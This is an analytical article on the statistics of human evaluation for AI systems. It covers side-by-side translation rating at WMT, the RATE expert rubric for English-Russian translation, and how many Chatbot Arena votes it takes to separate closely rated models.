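Human ratings can also be systematically wrong. From English to Serbian, some raters marked down translations just because they used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. A translation researcher re-rated nine of the translations on 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead of the human translation, but Claude 4 and the online service ONLINE-B, both near the top of the official ranking, did noticeably worse. One person's ratings of 40 documents can't replace the official ranking, but they suggest that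 some of its gaps depend on the raters' habits.

### Rating translations side by side

If each rating took less time, the same budget would cover more systems. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which raters see several translations of the same document at once. They mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100, so the scores are still absolute and can be averaged. Raters read the source only once per screen, and noticing an error in one translation may help them spot the same error in the next.

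The experiment used 97 English segments from the 2025 contest, each with ten Japanese translations, nine by machine systems and one by a professional. Two of the ten appeared twice to check whether raters were consistent. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four translations per screen, and two groups of raters completed every version.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters (points) | Average difference when one rater scores twice (points) | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
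|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which had the shortest rating time, the best agreement between raters and the highest ranking stability. Ranking stability is the average rank correlation between the ranking from a random subset of the ratings and the ranking from all of them. Six raters also gave the maximum number of translations they could handle at once, and only one of them named four.

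When raters saw three translations side by side instead of one at a time, the time per segment fell by 31%. The same budget would buy 45% more ratings, enough for about 26 systems instead of 18. If the organisers used the extra ratings on the same 18 systems, the smallest gap they could detect would shrink by about 17%, assuming the ratings were equally noisy.

Side-by-side rating may save less time in practice. Raters marked fewer errors when they saw three translations, which accounts for more than half of the time saved. Marking 1.9 errors would have taken about 67 seconds at 35.3 seconds per error, the average with three translations. The raters may have missed some errors, or stopped marking matters of taste once they saw that other translators had made similar choices.

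The comparison also uses a revised version of ESA as its baseline, with clearer instructions and a scale in steps of 5 points. In a separate test with one translation per screen, the revised version took 11% longer than the old one but reduced the average difference between raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points. If the same slowdown applies here, rating three translations per screen would take about 24% less time than the old protocol.

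The evidence that side-by-side rating distinguishes systems better is weaker than the evidence that it is faster. Stability rose only from 0.802 to 0.813. Raters agreed more with each other, but the gap between the highest and lowest average system scores shrank from 22.4 points with one translation per screen to 18.7 with three.

The ratings did not clearly separate the top two systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb. Gemini led by 0.3 points with one translation per screen, by 0.6 with three and by 0.1 with four, but trailed by 0.8 with two. The professional translation moved from fifth place to third when raters saw three translations instead of one. It had held sole first place in the official 2025 ranking, which used different raters and a larger set of the same kind of texts. The choice of raters and protocol can therefore affect the top of a ranking as much as the differences between systems.

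### Do neighbouring translations affect the score?

Seeing translations together could also introduce new biases, and Zouhar and colleagues tested for three. The first is position on the screen, since raters might read the first translation more carefully, but the scores hardly varied by position.

A rater who has found an error in one translation could find it more easily in a similar one on the same screen, which would lower the second translation's score. Each system appeared on several screens with different competitors, so the researchers tested for this effect by comparing a system's scores on screens with more similar and less similar translations. The average difference was only 0.2 points.

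A better translation on the same screen lowered a system's score slightly but consistently, by about half a point on average. With three translations per screen, the effect was 1.4 points by one of the two measures. That is more than the gap between the top two systems, but the researchers chose at random which translations appeared together, so every system was shown beside strong and weak ones in similar proportions and the effect largely averaged out.

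### The 2026 contest

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) promised in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate all systems and that the organisers would no longer use automatic measures to narrow the field. WMT (2026) planned to exclude only broken systems, or the weakest unconstrained ones if there were far too many entries. The organisers also decided not to publish preliminary automatic results. They planned side-by-side rating for 23 language pairs using Pearmut, a free annotation tool that also includes the protocol of Zouhar and colleagues.

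Entrants had meanwhile continued to use automated judges to improve their translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several translations of each segment, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one that wins the most comparisons. An automatic ranking based on similar judges would probably favour such a system even where people saw no improvement.

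Side-by-side rating alone doesn't save enough time to cover twice as many systems. As WMT explained to participants, the organisers therefore combined it with dynamic sampling, in which raters see weaker systems less and less often as results come in. This directs the budget to comparisons between systems of similar quality, which need by far the most ratings.

But with dynamic sampling, the translations shown together are no longer chosen at random. As weak systems drop out, the leaders appear more often beside other strong translations, which slightly lowers their scores. A system rated mostly on early screens would then have an advantage of perhaps half a point over one rated mostly on later screens. Comparing systems only where they appeared on the same screen would remove most of this bias.

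WMT also changed the human reference, specifying that any references for the 2026 texts would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Such references are cheaper, but they are less useful for judging whether a system translates as well as a professional working from scratch.

The organisers presented their findings, titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", in Budapest in November 2026, according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

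Cohere has compared the difficulty of the 2024 and 2026 texts directly. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues had people mark errors in translations by the same system on both sets and counted the segments with at least one major error:

| Target language | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Spanish | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
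| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Chinese | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The 2026 texts were harder in seven of the nine languages, about equally hard in Italian and easier in Korean. The two evaluations took place in different months and used different competing systems, different rating-scale labels and some different raters. The researchers think the change in labels had little effect on which errors raters marked as major. Longer segments would also raise the percentage because they offer more chances for an error. The lead author helps organise WMT, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest.

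If the averages are about right, detecting real differences takes fewer segments with the harder texts. Suppose a new system makes major errors in half as many segments as this one. By the sample-size formula for an unpaired comparison, detecting that improvement with 80% power takes about 260 segments from the 2024 texts and about 160 from the 2026 texts. This assumes that the new system halves the error rate on both sets, which is less likely if the remaining errors in the harder texts are ones that all systems make.

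## Sharper criteria and expert raters: the RATE experiment

The near-perfect scores of 2024 could mean that the translations had hardly any flaws, or that raters working quickly missed them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had professional translators re-rate some of that year's English-to-Russian contest entries with a new rubric and no time pressure. The translators marked about seven times as many errors as the contest's raters had, and their scores separated almost all the systems.

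### The RATE rubric

RATE has ten main error types. Four concern meaning: mistranslation, omission, overtranslation (adding detail that the source doesn't have) and undertranslation (losing detail, or leaving words in the source language). The other six concern form: grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, wrongly rendered names, and translating things that should stay unchanged, such as computer code. The guidelines give an example of undertranslation in which a Russian translation of "Drain the fluid from the FRONT differential" uses a word for any liquid, although the source means gear oil.

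The core version of MQM, the more detailed of the contest's two protocols, has 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200. Popov and colleagues argue that with so many overlapping labels, raters have to choose arbitrarily. Their own protocol has no separate error type for wrong terminology, for instance, because raters find it hard to agree on which words count as terms.

Raters give each error a severity from 1 (debatable or negligible) to 5 (critical), whereas the older protocols distinguish only minor and major errors. The raters then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 twice, once for accuracy and once for fluency. The overall score is the average of the two.

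The marked errors give two further scores, and lower is better for both. The RATE score is the sum of the severities. The other score approximates MQM by counting 5 points for each error of severity 4 or 5, 1 point for severity 2 or 3, and nothing for severity 1. A translation with one error each of severity 5, 3 and 1 has a RATE score of 9 and an MQM score of 6. The conversion makes the results comparable with older ratings but discards most of the detail that the five levels add.

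### Three ratings of the same translations

The experiment covered 497 segments of news, fiction, social media and speech. Each had eight translations, seven from top-rated systems in the contest and one by a human, for a total of 3,976 segment–system pairs. Thirteen professional translators, who had passed a practical test and an interview, rated them with RATE.

A control group rated the same translations with ESA, the simpler protocol that the contest had used. Its members were native Russian speakers with certified advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. Popov and colleagues nevertheless describe them as better qualified than the contest required.

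| | Contest raters | Control group | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Approximate labour for the whole set | 38 hours | 163 hours | 418 hours |
| Errors found per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Clusters by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters by error count (MQM score) | 4 | 5 | 8 |
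| Gap in overall score between first and seventh place | 4.9 points | 8.0 points | 9.6 points |

The hours are approximate because they are the median times multiplied by 3,976, and a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest ratings take. The professionals needed a median of 14.39 minutes for a news segment but only 3.84 for a social media post. Calculating the hours separately for each of the four kinds of text and adding them up gives about 508 hours instead of 418. Even that may be too low. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 600 translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests, recorded a median of 14 minutes per segment for experts, but the total labour works out at 21 minutes per segment.

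The contest's figure of 34 seconds is also uncertain. It matches one from an English-to-German experiment in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced ESA, so it probably doesn't describe the Russian ratings. Raters in the 2025 contest took about 68 seconds per English-to-Russian segment. At that speed, the contest's rating would have taken 75 hours, and the professionals' median time would be between five and six times as long instead of eleven.

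The extra time did make the differences between systems look larger. By the inverse-square rule, detecting a gap of 9.6 points takes only about a quarter as many ratings as detecting a gap of 4.9, provided the ratings are equally noisy. On that untested assumption, contest-style raters could have reached the same statistical power by rating four times as many segments, which would have taken about 150 hours, compared with 418 hours of expert work. The contest's complete English-to-Russian data, which include more texts, yield only one more cluster than the 497 segments.

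### Rater skill or a better rubric

The control group used the contest's protocol and still found five times as many errors as the contest's raters. By overall score, it raised the number of clusters from 2 to 6, and the professionals with RATE added only one more, so most of this gain doesn't depend on the new rubric. By error count, the control group added one cluster and the professionals added three more. Those three can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because the professionals also differed from the control group in skill and time.

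The eight clusters also come from the MQM score, which merges the five severity levels back into two. The RATE score puts the human translation and the two best systems in one cluster. If finer severity levels were the reason for the better separation, the RATE score should separate the systems at least as well as the MQM score.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues provide separate evidence that raters differ greatly even under one protocol. They had ten professionals with MQM experience repeat part of the contest's English-to-German MQM rating from 2023. The original raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones marked 0.53, but the two groups put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order. Finding many more errors may change a ranking very little, although some of those pairs differed enough in quality for any careful rater to order them. Error counts also depend on the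 procedure. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters recorded three times as many errors in about the same time when software had marked likely errors in advance.

A fair test of the rubric would have the same raters use both protocols, which Popov and colleagues say they couldn't afford. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) comes closer to separating the effect of the protocol from that of the raters' expertise. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same texts on the same scale, while another group of professionals marked errors.

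The follow-up holds the rubric constant instead. Professional translators and assessors with qualifications like those of the control group both used RATE, and the researchers compared their work with that of two other experts:

| Raters using RATE | Share of the reference experts' errors found | Share of translation pairs in the same order as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, two translations side by side | 46.8% | 75.3% |
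| Assessors, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 68.0% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 65.0% |

Seeing two translations together raised the share of errors the assessors found by 7.5 points, as much as the professionals' advantage over them. Layout may therefore explain part of the control group's gain in the original experiment, because both new groups saw all eight translations of a segment at once, whereas the standard ESA interface shows one. However, Zouhar and colleagues found that raters marked fewer errors side by side, so the effect may depend on the instructions or the language.

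The follow-up's costs make the case for experts weaker still. One expert rating costs about 4.89 dollars and one assessor rating about 65 cents, a ratio of 7.5. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order, so the experts are 25.3 points better than chance and the assessors 18.0. By the inverse-square rule, one expert verdict is then worth about

$$\left(\frac{25.3}{18.0}\right)^2 \approx 2.0$$

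assessor verdicts. The estimate is rough. There were only 300 pairs, so the 7.3-point difference between the groups is barely larger than its unpaired margin of error. Using other experts as the reference may also favour raters with the same training.

Cheaper ratings help only if the tester spends the savings well. Popov and colleagues had the control group rate the whole set two more times, bringing its total labour to about 490 hours, but the averaged scores still formed the same number of clusters. Spending the money on ratings of new segments, instead of the same 497, would have added more statistical power. Only better raters will help with errors that assessors can't recognise at all.

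### How secure the extra clusters are

Eight clusters among eight translations means that every system differs significantly from its neighbours. One of those gaps is between Claude 3.5, with an MQM score of 9.27, and the human translation, with 9.38. That is a surprisingly small difference to detect with 497 segments, since one major error alone adds 5 points to a segment's score. The professionals marked 1.74 major and 2.59 minor errors per segment on average. If these errors fell purely at random, the variance of a segment's score would be

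$$\sigma^2 = 5^2 \times 1.74 + 1^2 \times 2.59 \approx 46$$

which gives a standard deviation of 6.8 points and a 95% margin of about 0.8 points on the gap between two systems. The gap of 0.11 is far smaller than that, and real scores probably vary more, because long segments contain more errors than short ones.

The significance test may explain the contradiction. Popov and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of segment scores and ignores how far apart they are. Two systems with almost equal averages can therefore differ significantly if, for example, one makes small errors in many segments and the other makes serious errors in a few. Such a result shows that the systems fail in different ways, but not that one is better on average. Claude 3.5 and the human translation are tied on the RATE score, which weights the same marked errors differently.

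The three groups of raters also ranked the best translations differently. By overall score, GPT-4, ONLINE-G and Llama 3 took the last three places each time, but the first five places changed. The contest's raters and the control group put Dubformer, a commercial translation system, first, while the professionals put the human translation 0.07 points ahead of it. By error count, the contest's raters put the human translation first, the control group Claude 3.5, and the professionals Dubformer.

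So the groups agree about the weaker systems and disagree about the best ones, where a ranking matters most. Statistical significance indicates how likely the same kind of raters would be to find the gap again on other texts, not which group is right. Thirteen translators who trained on the same guidelines could all penalise literal phrasing more than ordinary readers would, and this would produce consistent gaps.

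The marked errors suggest that the raters disagreed about what counts as an error. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the contest's raters had found, so those errors were mostly uncontroversial. But the professionals marked only 65% of the control group's errors, and the control group marked 52% of the professionals' errors. Two members of the control group overlapped by 59% on average. The professionals and the control group therefore differed about as much as two members of the control group did on average, and some of the additional errors in the results are probably matters of taste.

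Five of the paper's six authors work at Yandex, a Russian technology company that makes one of the eight translation systems, and the control group consisted of in-house evaluators. The results don't obviously favour the company, whose system came fifth by overall score in both the contest's rating and the professionals', and fourth in the control group's. The experiment covers only one language pair. Popov and colleagues see no strong reason to expect a different outcome for other pairs, but they consider RATE most useful for languages where machine translation is already close to human quality.

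### Accuracy and fluency

The separate scores reveal a difference that an overall score hides:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Unbabel Tower | 76.06 | 81.05 | 78.56 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.48 | 77.26 | 74.37 |
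| Llama 3 | 71.36 | 68.98 | 70.17 |

Two machine systems were more accurate than the human translation, but none was as fluent. With equal weights, the human translation and Dubformer are nearly tied. Dubformer ranks above the human translation only if accuracy counts for more than 51.4% of the total. The order of the top two therefore depends on the weights, which more ratings cannot determine. The weights should depend on the text. A reader of a repair manual needs to know the right kind of oil, while a reader of a novel may care more about style.

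That choice is implicit in the older protocols. ESA's scale is based on how much of the meaning a translation preserves, which favours accuracy. MQM also favours accuracy, because errors of meaning tend to be major. The professionals found about twice as many errors of form as of meaning, but rated the errors of form less severe on average, at 2.74 against 3.89.

The comparison includes only one human translation, so it can't establish that human translators in general are less accurate than machines. Other evidence suggests that fluency was still a weakness of translation systems a year later. Manakhimova and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, found that the systems often kept English word order and translated set phrases too rigidly, like beginners in a translation course.

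### What a second expert panel would show

The best way to check the professionals' ranking would be to have a second group of translators, recruited and trained separately, rate the same segments with the same rubric. If they separated the same neighbouring systems in the same order, the first group very likely detected real differences between the translations. If they produced as many clusters but in a different order, the clusters would reflect each group's rating habits. If they found no reliable gap between the leading systems, that would suggest the first result was partly chance.

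The follow-up comes close to this test because three experts rated every translation independently. But its 600 translations come from 14 sources, with 19 to 69 from each, which is too few to rank systems this close together. When choosing between two translations, its experts picked the same one about three times in four, on texts selected because the translations differed.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studies another use of additional raters, who review and correct an earlier rater's error annotations. This may catch oversights, but reviewers who see the earlier annotations can't independently check the first rater's habits.

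A second panel could rate only the human translation, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, since the disputed places are at the top. This would take about 157 hours at the professionals' median speed. Having half of the panel use ESA would also show how much the rubric itself contributes, though each half would need to rate enough segments to detect gaps of a point or less.

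## Chatbot Arena: how many votes a close comparison needs

Expert raters make each judgment more informative, but each expert rating in the follow-up to the RATE experiment cost almost five dollars. Public voting instead collects millions of free judgments from volunteers. The best-known voting site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Contrary Research put its total at over 3.5 million votes in September 2025, and by November 2026 the text leaderboard alone had 9.2 million. Even so, the votes don't yet show which of the top two models is better.

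### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A model's share of wins would be a poor basis for ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that finds the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

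$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If one model is rated 20 points higher, $10^{-20/400}$ is 0.891, so its expected win rate is 1/1.891, or 52.9%. A 100-point gap raises the expected win rate to 64%.

The formula also works for two models that were never paired directly but have opponents in common. This takes more votes than a direct match because the errors in two separate ratings add up. If $n$ direct votes are enough to separate two models, an indirect comparison needs about $2n$ votes for each model against evenly matched opponents, or $4n$ in total.

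### Votes needed for each gap

Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies the inverse-square rule to such votes. A win-or-lose vote between similar models has a variance of about one quarter. For a preference margin of $\delta$ and 90% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisive votes (those that aren't ties) is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

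A model that wins 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06 and needs about 731 votes. Combining this rule with the rating formula gives the votes needed in a direct match without ties:

| Rating gap | Win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 134 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 515 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 50,800 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | 1,270,000 |

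Lee advises testers to estimate the gap between two models from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before deciding how many to collect. A pilot that small can reveal a large gap, but it is too imprecise for planning around a small one. With 50 votes, the win rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so a result of 56% is compatible with anything from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 votes would be enough to tell the models apart, but no number would be enough at 50%.

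### The leaders in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Arena published these ratings for the top five models, with the range of ranks that each could hold:

| Model | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
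| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |

The gap between the first two models was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed Carbon at 1,527 and Argon at 1,520, a gap of 7 points, which is larger but still within that margin.

The possible ranks are conservative because Arena treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Carbon led Muse Wonder, a model from Meta, by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The lead is statistically significant by the usual test, but the two models' intervals overlap slightly, so Muse Wonder could still rank first.

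With a gap of 4 points, both intervals must shrink to about ±2 to stop overlapping. By the inverse-square rule, Carbon would need roughly 107,000 votes and Argon 130,000. None of the top ten models had more than about 84,000. The total for the whole leaderboard of more than 400 models rose by only about 50,000 votes between Arena's pages of 18 and 22 November.

The top scores can be even closer in narrower categories. In software and IT services, Arena (2026) rated the top two models 1,549 and 1,548. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 1.27 million votes between those two models, while the category had 3.1 million votes across all models.

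### What ties add

Lee's rule leaves out ties, but Arena's official ratings count a tie as half a win for each model, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). About a quarter of the leading models' votes are ties, based on a comparison of the main leaderboard with Arena's version without ties.

Leaving out ties stretches the scale. The gap between second and fourth place rises from 15 to 21 points, and the two models' intervals widen from ±5 and ±6 to ±7 and ±8. The gap is about twice its margin of error with or without ties, so ties add almost no information about which model is better. They do affect how to read the table of votes needed. If a quarter of votes are ties, detecting a published gap of 20 points takes about 2,400 votes, 1,800 of them decisive, rather than 3,200 decisive votes.

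Counting ties as half votes does not make differences harder to detect if the correct variance is used. Lee calculates that it does, but that calculation uses the variance of win-or-lose votes, and votes that include ties vary less.

Ties help show how much the choice of model matters. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. Suppose half of all voters declare a tie, and one model wins 55% of the decisive votes. Then only 27.5% of all voters prefer that model and 22.5% prefer its rival, but a buyer who sees only the 55% can't tell that half the voters had no preference.

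### How common near ties are

Lee calls a pair of models a near tie if the margin is 0.10 or less. In the Arena data, 17.6% of well-sampled pairs met this definition, but that is only 6 of 34 pairs. The paper states that near ties need 500 or more votes, but that figure comes from the median margin among the six pairs, 0.072, which needs 506. By the paper's formula, near ties with wider margins need fewer votes, down to 263 at a margin of exactly 0.10.

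Most comparisons in these data were easy. The median margin was 0.321 (an 82% win rate), which takes 26 votes to detect. Lee explains that pairs with clear differences tended to attract more votes, and the data also include models of very different strength.

Today's leading models are much closer. In mid-November, about 70 models were within 70 rating points of first place, a gap that corresponds to a margin of 0.10. The top 15 were all within 36 points of each other, so every pair among them was nearly tied.

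Lee found near ties in other kinds of output too. They made up 14.2% of 5,016 image comparisons and 41% of 66 pairs of coding models, even though voters on the coding site could run the programs. A program that works can still be hard to read or awkward to use, so running the code doesn't settle which of two programs people prefer. These percentages are not directly comparable, because Lee measured image margins separately for each prompt and some image and code margins rest on as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good models would appear to differ by more than 0.10 about a third of the time.

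### Choosing which prompts get the votes

Lee proves that collecting more votes on prompts where voters see a difference can't help much when the difference is spread evenly across kinds of prompt. The information in a vote grows with the square of the margin on that kind of prompt. If one model wins 52% of the time on poems, code and travel advice alike, a vote on code gives as much information as a vote on poems, so moving votes between them gains nothing.

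Steering votes toward certain kinds of prompt can also backfire when nobody knows on which kinds the models differ, because those kinds may receive too few votes. In the worst case, no policy does substantially better than giving each kind of prompt its natural share of votes.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt, and one model wins 70% of the votes on code but 50% on everything else. Its overall win rate is 52%, a lead that takes about 6,600 votes to detect. On code alone, 66 votes would be enough. Two-stage screening tries to find the kinds of prompt where the models differ most. The tester first collects a few votes on every kind, keeps the 10% to 30% of kinds with the largest margins, and collects the remaining votes on those.

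With ten kinds of prompt, Lee's rule of thumb is at least 23 votes per kind in the first stage. With so few votes, each win rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the screening often keeps the wrong kinds. In Lee's simulations, screening still saved votes when the difference between the models was concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, because the selected prompts contained a disproportionate share of that difference. The screening votes were wasted when the difference was spread evenly.

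Screening helped little on real votes. When Lee replayed existing Arena votes with prompts grouped into broad types, for example by language, screening didn't improve power on average. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written to distinguish models, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs. This gain has little practical value, since a test with a 5% significance level finds a difference 5% of the time even when there is none. Even if screening shows that two models differ on the selected prompts, an overall rating still requires votes on the natural mix of prompts.

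### Why curated prompts vary less

Arena users ask for whatever interests them, such as film recommendations or poems, so the preferred model can change with the prompt and the voter's taste. MT-Bench instead uses fixed tasks in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, where a stronger model tends to win more consistently. For the same pairs of models, Lee found that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench.

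That ratio probably overstates the effect of curation. On Arena, almost every prompt for a given pair of models receives only one vote, so the prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%. Any disagreement between voters then looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, which average out some of that disagreement. Adding the variation within prompts reduces the ratio of the reported medians from about 1.5 to 1.3.

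The evidence that MT-Bench produces larger margins is also mixed. Lee reports that a typical comparison with 50 votes had a stronger signal on MT-Bench than on Arena, but MT-Bench's median margin across all pairs was smaller, at 0.285 compared with 0.321. MT-Bench results apply only to the skills its 80 questions test, while Arena's votes reflect what its users ask.

In November 2025, Arena introduced an Expert leaderboard that uses only the 5.5% of users' prompts that need the most specific knowledge and reasoning (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The company says these prompts separate models more sharply. But if they receive 5.5% of the votes, the margin between two models has to be about 4.3 times as large to give the same statistical power as the full set.

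### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Their method estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all ratings. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in an older Arena dataset moved one version of GPT-4 from first to second place, behind another version.

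In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker opponents, ranked 43rd and 45th. Bradley–Terry ratings are unusually sensitive to such upsets. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two random votes would almost never have the same effect. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking. When two competitors are practically tied, very little data decides their order, as overlapping intervals on a leaderboard already indicate. But some of Arena's rankings based on intervals were also fragile, and a model could lose its sole first place if a small share of votes was removed.

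On MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this greater robustness to expert raters and carefully designed questions. The comparison with Arena can't isolate those causes, because MT-Bench included only six models and the gaps between models also affect how many votes must be removed. To make Arena more robust, Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts, and sending specialised questions to people who can judge the answers.

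### When more voters don't help

More votes reduce random error, including the error from careless voters. If 10% of people vote at random, the margin shrinks by a tenth, and a comparison needs about 23% more votes. Adding votes keeps reducing this error only if the votes are independent. If every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.0001, an unlimited number would carry no more information than 10,000 independent votes, too few to detect a 10-point gap. Lee found no sign of correlated votes on the same prompt, but Arena users so rarely share a prompt that the check was very unlikely to detect any correlation.

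Extra votes also don't correct a preference that voters share. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, argues that Arena users reward confident, heavily formatted answers over correct ones. It cites a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that answered a question about the time with bullet points and emojis. The company also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the votes were random. Taken literally, that figure would mean that the votes contain no information about quality, which is hard to reconcile with a leaderboard where newer models generally rank far above older ones. The Maverick example is better evidence that developers can tune a model to voters' tastes.

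Arena adjusts its chat ratings for style features such as length and formatting. Such an adjustment covers only the features it measures, and its effect depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard to unadjusted ratings because style affected votes differently in search.

### Selective testing

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Developers could publish the best variant's score and withhold the others.

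This inflates ratings even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high by chance. The researchers submitted the same image-reading model from the AI company Cohere twice, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

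Arena replied that the intervals of the identical models overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but choosing the best of many variants exploits this noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. By the same reasoning, testing 27 equally good variants would produce a gain of about 10 points.

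Arena's figure of 11 points is more realistic for equally good variants, but it is still larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place in late November 2026. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 reduces the bias to about 7 points, and adding 12,000 reduces it to about 2.

Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark. That is reasonable if the variants really differ and Arena's voters are the intended users. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that Arena's first reply did not mention the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

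A second dispute concerns access to votes and prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, ten times the highest rate for a model from the smaller developer Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. This also collects more votes on the closest comparisons, but it gives large developers more prompts to learn from.

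Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a separate test of 500 prompts scored by an automated judge. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it does not measure how much that training would raise a rating based on human votes.

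### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants, limit their number, sample models more fairly, and remove old models evenly and openly. They found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

Arena says that all developers may test several variants and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. It didn't agree to publish every private score, but it promised to mark retired models clearly. In September 2025, it began to label a model's rating as preliminary until enough votes had arrived after release, and to exclude users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

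In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to comparisons that occur very often. This reduces the influence of the most frequently shown models but widens the confidence intervals, so more models are tied. Arena also tightened its filters for prompts that ask a model to reveal its identity and for repeated prompts. The repeated-prompt filters remove about 10% of votes.

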